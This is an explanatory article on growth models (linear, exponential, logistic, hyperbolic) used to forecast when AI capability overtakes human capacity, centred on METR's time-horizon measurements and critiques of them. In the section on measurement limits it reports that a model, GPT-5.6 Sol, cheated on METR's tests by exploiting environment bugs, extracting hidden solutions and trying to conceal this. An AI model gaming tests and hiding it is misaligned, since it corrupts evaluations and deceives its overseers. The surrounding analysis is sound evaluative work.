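# Exponential and Linear Growth Models in Comparing AI Capability with Human Capacity

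## What do the growth models say, and how are they used to compare AI with people?

A growth model is a formula that describes how a quantity changes over time. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), writers use growth models to compare the abilities of machines and people and to estimate when one will overtake the other. They usually claim that AI improves exponentially, by the same factor in each period, while people improve linearly, by the same amount in each period, or not at all. If both trends continue, the AI curve eventually crosses the human line. Many AI forecasts are in effect estimates of when this will happen, known as the crossing date.

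An AI model is a program whose abilities come from adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models with one another and sometimes with people. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Mustafa Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft AI, argues in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* that people "evolved for a linear world". They expect walking for twice as long to take them twice as far, and that intuition fails when applied to AI. His evidence is training compute, which rose from roughly 10¹⁴ operations for early systems in 2010 to more than 10²⁶ for today's largest models. This trillionfold increase amounts to about forty doublings in sixteen years, or one about every five months.

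Other writers measure what the models can do. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, an October 2026 post in Ethan Mollick's AI newsletter, One Useful Thing, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The post counts eight doublings of the time horizon since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

The human side of the comparison varies even more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), contrasts the speed of AI progress with the slowness of government. He writes that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act at all. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) compares AI with the human mind and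 expects AI to surpass it within a couple of years, if it has not already.

Some dispute that the AI curve is exponential. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a flattening curve to the time-horizon data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google look nothing like the famous charts.

### From Malthus to Kurzweil

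The argument is much older than computers. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus compared the growth of population and food in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. The population of the United States had doubled in twenty-five years, and he took this as the rate for any unchecked population. He assumed that every twenty-five years Britain could increase its food production by the amount it produced at the start, though he thought this far too generous. Every twenty-five years, population would then grow as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and food as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

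Malthus started with 7 million people and enough food to feed them. After 25 years both have doubled and nobody is worse off. After 50 years there are 28 million people and food for 21 million. After a century there are 112 million people and food for 35 million, which leaves 77 million with no food. Malthus set no limit on food production, and his argument doesn't need one, because a quantity that keeps doubling will eventually exceed any quantity that grows by fixed steps, however large the steps.

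He did not expect those 77 million people ever to exist. People have to eat, so the slower growth of food limits the growth of population, and he was writing about the misery this causes. The AI argument uses the same arithmetic but usually leaves out any such limit. Nothing in a typical chart makes AI's growth depend on human capacity, so the AI curve crosses the human line.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) applied the contrast between linear and exponential growth to technology and to what people expect of it. He argued that most forecasters hold an "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that the pace of recent years will continue. This mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks much like a straight line. He contrasted this view with a "historical exponential" one, in which the pace of progress itself doubles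 about every decade. At that rate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is an attempt to explain why. Each stage of a technology supplies tools for building the next, so engineers with better computers can design still better ones faster. In his simplified model, the computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, and that stock grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions imply exponential growth. When he also assumes that spending on computing grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which he calls "double" exponential growth. As evidence, he plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966,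 and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil argued that growth can stay exponential as long as a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. Each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau, but a chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Engineers had already moved from electromechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019.

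### Four growth formulas

In the formulas below, x is the quantity, t is time and x₀ is the value at the start.

**Linear growth** adds a fixed amount m in each period:

x(t) = x₀ + m·t

Linear growth comes from a process whose output does not depend on how much has already accumulated. Suleyman's walker is one example, and a workshop that makes ten chairs a week is another.

**Exponential growth** multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor in each period. With T as the doubling time, the formula is

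x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Growth is exponential when it is proportional to the amount already there, as with dividing bacteria or savings at compound interest. As an equation, this is dx/dt = k·x, where k is about 0.69 divided by the doubling time T. Exponential growth can be slow, and savings at one per cent interest take about seventy years to double. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) explains the term with the phrase "number keeps going up faster", which is too broad because it also fits the square of t. With t in years, the square takes about 4 years to go from 100 to 200 and about 41 to go from 10,000 to 20,000, whereas an exponential takes the same time for both.

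**Logistic growth** gives the S-curve. K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and M the date of the inflection point, when growth per period stops rising and begins to fall:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − M)))

Logistic growth occurs when something multiplies in limited surroundings, such as bacteria in a dish with limited nutrient. Its rate of growth is r·x·(1 − x/K), where x is the current size, r is the growth rate without limits, and K is the ceiling. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x nears K, the bracket and the growth rate both shrink towards zero. The inflection point is at half the ceiling.

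**Hyperbolic growth** is faster than exponential, and its formula reaches infinity on a finite date D:

x(t) = C / (D − t)

Hyperbolic growth occurs when a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. In some models of early human population, more people means more inventors, whose inventions let the land feed more people. The amount added per unit of time is proportional to the square of the quantity x, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If x starts at 1 and the curve becomes infinite at time D, ten years away, x doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so any real process must stop following this curve before D.

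*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the word "singularity" to the mathematical term for a point where a function breaks down, usually because it grows towards infinity. Kurzweil uses it for an event he expects by 2045, when people will have merged with machine intelligence. His own curve has no mathematical singularity, as he acknowledges. Double exponential growth is steeper than exponential growth, but it remains finite at every date.

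### Logarithmic axes

Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic one they stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. The logarithm (to base 2) of the exponential formula is

log₂ x = log₂ x₀ + t/T

The right-hand side is a starting value plus a fixed amount per year, which is the formula for linear growth. An exponential is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

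Kurzweil gives the example of the Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years in the 1980s, when hardly anyone noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, again in two years. The later rise is a thousand times taller on a linear axis, but the two are the same height on a logarithmic axis because each is two doublings.

On a logarithmic chart, linear growth appears as a curve that gets less steep over time. A logistic curve starts out nearly straight and then levels off, while a hyperbolic curve bends upwards. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, a post from mid-2026, describes several measures of AI's working ability as rising at a "better than exponential rate". That would look like a line getting steeper, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

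### A crossing date worked through

Suppose human capacity starts at 100 units and gains 2 a year, so after t years it is 100 + 2t. AI capability starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, so after t years it is 2^t. The last column of the table shows AI with the same start and early growth rate, but on an S-curve that levels off at 90 units.

| Year | People | AI, exponential | AI, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
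| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 108 | 16 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 112 | 64 | 37.6 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 53.1 |
| 8 | 116 | 256 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,024 | 82.8 |

AI's exponential curve crosses the human line after about 6.8 years. AI's score is just over half the human score in year 6 and more than double it in year 8.

If people start at 200 instead of 100, the crossing comes at about 7.8 years, roughly one doubling time later. For a flat human line at height H, the crossing comes at exactly T · log₂(H/x₀), where T is AI's doubling time and x₀ is its starting level, so doubling H delays the crossing by exactly T. Changing the doubling time matters far more. If AI doubles every two years rather than every year, the original crossing moves from 6.8 years to 14.

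Kurzweil relied on the same property. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. He accepted that his figure for the brain might be wrong by orders of magnitude, but estimated that an error of a factor of 100 would shift his dates by only about six years.

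On the S-curve, AI never overtakes people. For the first two years its values are almost the same as the exponential's. The curve reaches its inflection point after about six and a half years, at 45 units, and then levels off towards 90, while the human line starts at 100 and keeps rising. If the ceiling is 200 instead, AI passes people after about 8.1 years, but people, still gaining 2 units a year, retake the lead around year 50.

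### The assumptions behind the date

Any projected date for AI capability to overtake human capacity depends on the assumptions that both are measured in the same unit, that AI capability keeps following the same growth curve, and that the line for human capacity is drawn in the right place.

The worked example used imaginary units, so it could assume a shared one. A real comparison needs a unit that measures both AI and people. Kurzweil used calculations per second, though he conceded that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability. Smith grants that intelligence, unlike distance or time, has no single undisputed measure, and argues instead from particular feats, such as gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Suleyman uses training compute, which measures what goes into a model. A forecaster would also need to know how much compute corresponds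 to a person to get a crossing date from it.

The shape of the curve matters because the point where AI reaches the human level normally lies beyond the data. IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* uses a doubling time of seven months to project that, by 2030, models will have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person a month. The month-long task is the human level here, and the date holds only if the doubling time stays at seven months until then.

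Finally, anyone comparing AI with people must choose a height and a slope for the human line. The height depends on whether AI is compared with an average adult, a specialist or a whole organisation. Kurzweil's line for a single brain is flat, although he expected people to enhance their own minds with the same technology. Faster linear growth makes little difference to the result. If people in the worked example gained 10 units a year instead of 2, AI would still catch them after about seven and a half years. The delay is much longer if human capacity compounds. If it started at 100 and doubled every two years, AI would need more than thirteen years to catch up, and if it doubled every year, as AI does, the two lines would be parallel on a logarithmic axis and never meet.

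## How is AI capability measured against human work?

Working time is the most widely used unit for comparing AI with people. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, times people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

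The two hours are the person's time, not the model's. METR tests models as agents, which act through software tools over many steps. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for its latest measurements.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks in three sets. The 66 shortest are single steps in a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One of these, which takes about an hour, is to study examples of data in two formats and write a program that converts one to the other. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A computer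 scores every task.

To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of them. These professionals had about five years' experience on average and generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than the ordinary mean does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. The researchers had no human attempts for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

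Each model attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks give partial scores, and there the researchers counted a run as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance. They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. The S-curve of growth uses the same logistic function, but here the function is applied to task length instead of time, so it doesn't imply that progress will level off.

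Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, with natural logarithms. The formula gives it an 89% chance of succeeding at a ten-minute task, 80% at a 24-minute task, 50% at a two-hour task and 23% at an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 24 minutes.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, from 2025.

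They trust the slope more than any single point on the line. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI given their length, every model's measured horizon is too long, and the line is higher but no steeper. Even a tenfold error would move a crossing date by only 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years at this pace.

### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. It also moved its tests to new software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table show values from that revision. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The Claude models are Anthropic's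 and the others are OpenAI's.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
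| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | lower bound only |

The revision left the long-run doubling time unchanged but shortened the recent ones. The last column below shows the revised doubling times as growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised |
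|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The long-run figure mixes old and new estimates, because METR kept the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The recent trend got steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. So the doubling time depends partly on which tasks are in the suite, and extrapolating at 89 days rather than 196 also relies on a much shorter stretch of data.

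METR made a smaller revision on 3 March 2026 to correct a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours.

### Too few long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and by 2026 the best models were failing very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

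This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, compared with about three times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes her colleague David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could be real or could be a statistical artefact.

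METR then declined to endorse its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Depending on how METR scores those runs, the time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, a gap of between four and five doublings, which would take more than a year even at the fastest rate in the table above.

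METR responded by building harder tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one, and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still rising exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed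 the more creative tests and said he was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks.

### Which people, and which work

The vertical axis of METR's chart is in human hours, which depend on who is timed. The people METR times start a task with no background on it. An employee who has worked on the same code for years would often be much quicker. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real jobs from METR's software projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

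METR accepts the point and says a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. If the human line represents experienced staff, a given horizon equals far fewer hours of their work. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would delay a crossing date by about 16 to 28 months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or by 7 to 12 months if it doubles every 89 days.

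A second problem biases the human times in the opposite direction. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues based task lengths on the successful attempts alone. When half the people who try a task fail, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) corrects for this where data are available, by giving a task a longer estimated duration when fewer people succeed at it.

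In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes both the people METR timed and the tasks it gave them. He argues that the times rest on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers. There is some support for this, since METR averaged only three or four successful attempts per timed task on the longer tasks, and most of its baseliners had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. The direction of the bias is unclear, because very able people make the recorded times shorter while their lack of background makes them longer. The sample is smallest for tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for forecasts about whole days of work.

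Witkin also objects that the tasks are contrived, quoting METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

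To examine how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. The researchers also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from open-source software projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. That is shorter than the 143 days their own tasks gave for 2024 models, but they suspect the human time estimates for the easier faults are too low.

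These checks are a fair reply to the objection that the trend exists only on artificial tasks, but they give less support to the specific time horizons on the chart. Even the messiest tasks in the suite have an answer that a computer can mark, and METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. It found similar exponential trends outside software, but with different time horizons. Witkin is right that the chart can't show how close AI is to replacing a profession. METR likewise explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

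The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the increase in horizon from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within this 2-to-30-minute range.

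METR has tried comparing AI with people by cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run and put their expenditure horizons at between $0 and $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. The agents fell behind people as the budget grew. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and the test covers only one problem, which people had already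 worked on extensively, but it does compare the agents with a record of real human work.

### Half the time, or nearly always

Few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls a 50% success rate "a low bar" and points out that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. Writing after the results for Mythos Preview, he credits much of the recent advance to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check code.

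Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but have almost the same doubling time, 204 days against 207. If the ratio stays at five, the 80% requirement only delays any crossing date by 2.3 doublings. The ratio varies between models, however. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% on the original tasks but only 27 minutes at 80%, nearly eleven times shorter.

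METR says it does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. It expects the trend at 99% to look similar, but the horizon's length can only be guessed from formulas. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, as it would if the agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR's logistic curve, with the value of β used earlier, gives about three and a half minutes.

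However, a model with a 50% success rate overall can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it always completes could rely on it for those. A user who can easily check the results may not need an 80% success rate. Marcus's objection is valid for unsupervised work of many different kinds, where a success threshold of 80% or higher is the better comparison.

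### In-house records at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report published in November 2026, estimates how often agents independently finish tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents also often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

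Naam used these records to compare the 80% horizon inside each company with the 80% horizon that the trend in METR's chart would imply. For the company figures, he used OpenAI's report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the technical document for Google's newest model. He inferred the METR figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because direct METR measurements are missing or unreliable for many recent models. The ECI is a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks.

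When Naam matched each company's data with the ECI score of its own model, the inferred horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

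OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of Naam's estimate. A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each band of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12, and 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 13 minutes at 80% and 51 minutes at 50%. The in-house horizon therefore doubled about every five months at the 50% threshold, which is close to METR's rate since 2023, but barely changed at the 80% threshold. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% point lies well below both bands. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's finding of slow growth depends heavily on his choice of the 80% threshold.

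OpenAI warns that its growth figures may partly reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate each month.

One of three objections Naam considers is that ECI may be the wrong index for his comparison. Converting an ECI score into hours adds error, and METR's own measurements are poor at the top of the range, as the 24-fold spread for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. An error of that size would account for most of a 33-fold gap, but only if it ran in the right direction for both companies.

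Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. METR takes most of its task lengths from people who succeeded, so it knows those tasks can be done. But a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody could fix with the information available. If 15% of assignments are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%. The effect is much smaller at the 50% bar, where an agent would need to succeed at 59% of the possible tasks if 15% of assignments were impossible. This is a serious objection to any comparison at 80%, and measuring the human success rate on the same assignments would help show how large the effect is.

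The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare each company with its own model. Outsiders have little evidence about this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. But METR's index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which is the kind of evidence Naam distrusts, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Naam criticises Anthropic for the redactions and calls on it to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

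Part of the gap may come from whose hours each side counts. METR counts the hours of contractors new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their systems well, adjusting for METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long would shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Messier work and stricter standards of success could plausibly explain the rest. OpenAI could test this by timing outside contractors on a sample of the tasks its researchers delegate.

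## Does human capacity stand still, grow linearly or compound?

Writers use "human capacity" to mean one person's ability, the number of people doing a kind of work, what people achieve with their tools, or how fast institutions adapt to change or check new work. These have grown at very different rates, so whether human capacity stands still, grows linearly or compounds depends largely on which meaning is used.

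### One person's ability

The human baselines described earlier treat a skilled worker's ability as fixed, which is close to true over a few years. But over generations, intelligence test scores have risen. Test makers set the average score of a reference group at 100, and when a newer group takes an old test, its average is almost always well above 100. This rise, known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, was roughly linear through the twentieth century.

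Average IQ scores are commonly said to rise by three points a decade, which would add up to 30 points in a century. This rise is the best evidence that human capacity grows linearly. However, an IQ score gives a person's position relative to a reference group, so 130 does not mean 30% more ability than 100. The rise is also slow enough that a five- or ten-year forecast can treat human capacity as constant with little loss of accuracy.

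### The number of researchers

The number of people doing research grows faster. According to UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science*, the number of scientists worldwide rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, or about 3.3% a year. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, or 3.4% a year.

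This growth is exponential but slow. At 4% a year, the number of researchers doubles about every 18 years. Starting from ten million, it reaches 14.8 million after a decade, only slightly more than the 14 million that adding a fixed 400,000 a year would give. After fifty years, the totals are 71 million with 4% growth and 30 million with the fixed increase.

The starting figure is uncertain. Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *Counting Researchers*, cite UNESCO's figure of 7.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2013, but point out that any count depends on which training, jobs and outputs make someone a researcher. Growth of 3 or 4% a year also can't last indefinitely. The world's population grows by only about 1% a year, and that rate is falling, so the number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people go into research.

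### People who improve their own tools

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who worked on using computers to extend human abilities, thought that human performance inherently compounds. He divided an organisation's activities into three levels. At level A, people do their ordinary work. At level B, they improve how they do that work, and at level C, they get better at making those improvements.

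In the workshop that makes ten chairs a week, each level produces a different kind of growth. If the carpenters only make chairs, the total number they have made grows linearly. If they also improve their methods so that weekly output rises by 5% a year, output doubles in about 14 years. If they get better at finding improvements, so that the yearly gain rises from 5% to 6%, then 7% and so on, output doubles during the ninth year, and growth is faster than exponential. Engelbart called getting better at improvement "bootstrapping" and held that it depends on how people organise themselves, not on any particular technology.

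Engelbart never published a way to measure the effect. The Bootstrap Alliance, a group set up around his ideas, considered several formulas in 1997, but measurements of organisations that bootstrap in his sense remain hard to find. His claim is therefore more useful as an explanation of how human capacity could compound than as evidence of how fast it does.

Any chart with separate lines for people and AI has a problem if human capacity includes what people do with their tools, because better AI then raises the human line too. A model may overtake a person working without AI in the same year that a person working with AI moves further ahead of both.

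### Teller's graph of human adaptability

In *Thank You for Being Late* (2016), the journalist Thomas Friedman printed a graph that Astro Teller, the head of Google's research lab X, had drawn for him. It plots the rate of change against time, with technology as a steepening curve and human adaptability as a gently rising line. According to WorkingNation's report of a later talk by Friedman, technology has already overtaken people's ability to adapt.

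Friedman supports his claim with a story about institutions. In Carnegie Council's *Thank You for Being Late* (2017), the transcript of a talk, he lists products that arrived around 2007, including the iPhone, Android and the Kindle. He argues that political reform and regulation, which he calls "social technologies", should have kept pace but "completely froze" because of the events of 2008. On this account, institutions stalled after a shock rather than improving linearly. He also compares exponential growth to a car accelerating onto a motorway, but a car that accelerates at a constant rate gains speed linearly.

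Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* objects that Friedman never defines technology, its rate of change or human adaptability. The objection is sound because, without units, nobody can check the height or slope of either line, and the point where they cross is just where Teller drew it. Gizmodo Australia adds that critics of technology have made the same argument since the Industrial Revolution, and that it is the premise of Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*.

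*Martec’s Law*, a post on a marketing-technology blog, gives organisations an even flatter curve. Its author holds that technology changes exponentially while organisations change logarithmically, so each step of organisational change takes longer than the last. An organisation that made one unit of change by its second year would make a second by its fourth and a third by its eighth. This curve is also a sketch, which the author drew after what the post calls an epiphany.

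How quickly people take up a new product is one measurable stand-in for adaptability. The 2024 blog post *the illusion of acceleration* disputes the popular charts in which each invention spreads faster than the one before. It argues that showing a general speed-up requires comparing different kinds of technology, and that landlines and mobile phones are too alike. The post also plots two technologies introduced almost eight decades apart that spread at the same rate. Two examples can't establish a general rule, but they count against the idea that adoption always speeds up. The gap between technology and institutions may well be widening, but none of these charts measures it.

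### AI researchers against human researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. They measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. From this they argue that AI able to do research would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

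The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two estimates. The first is that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04. The second estimate is that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold each year. If companies use both gains to run more copies, they can run 25 times as many each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is probably too low, since companies could use some of the gains to run smarter models instead.

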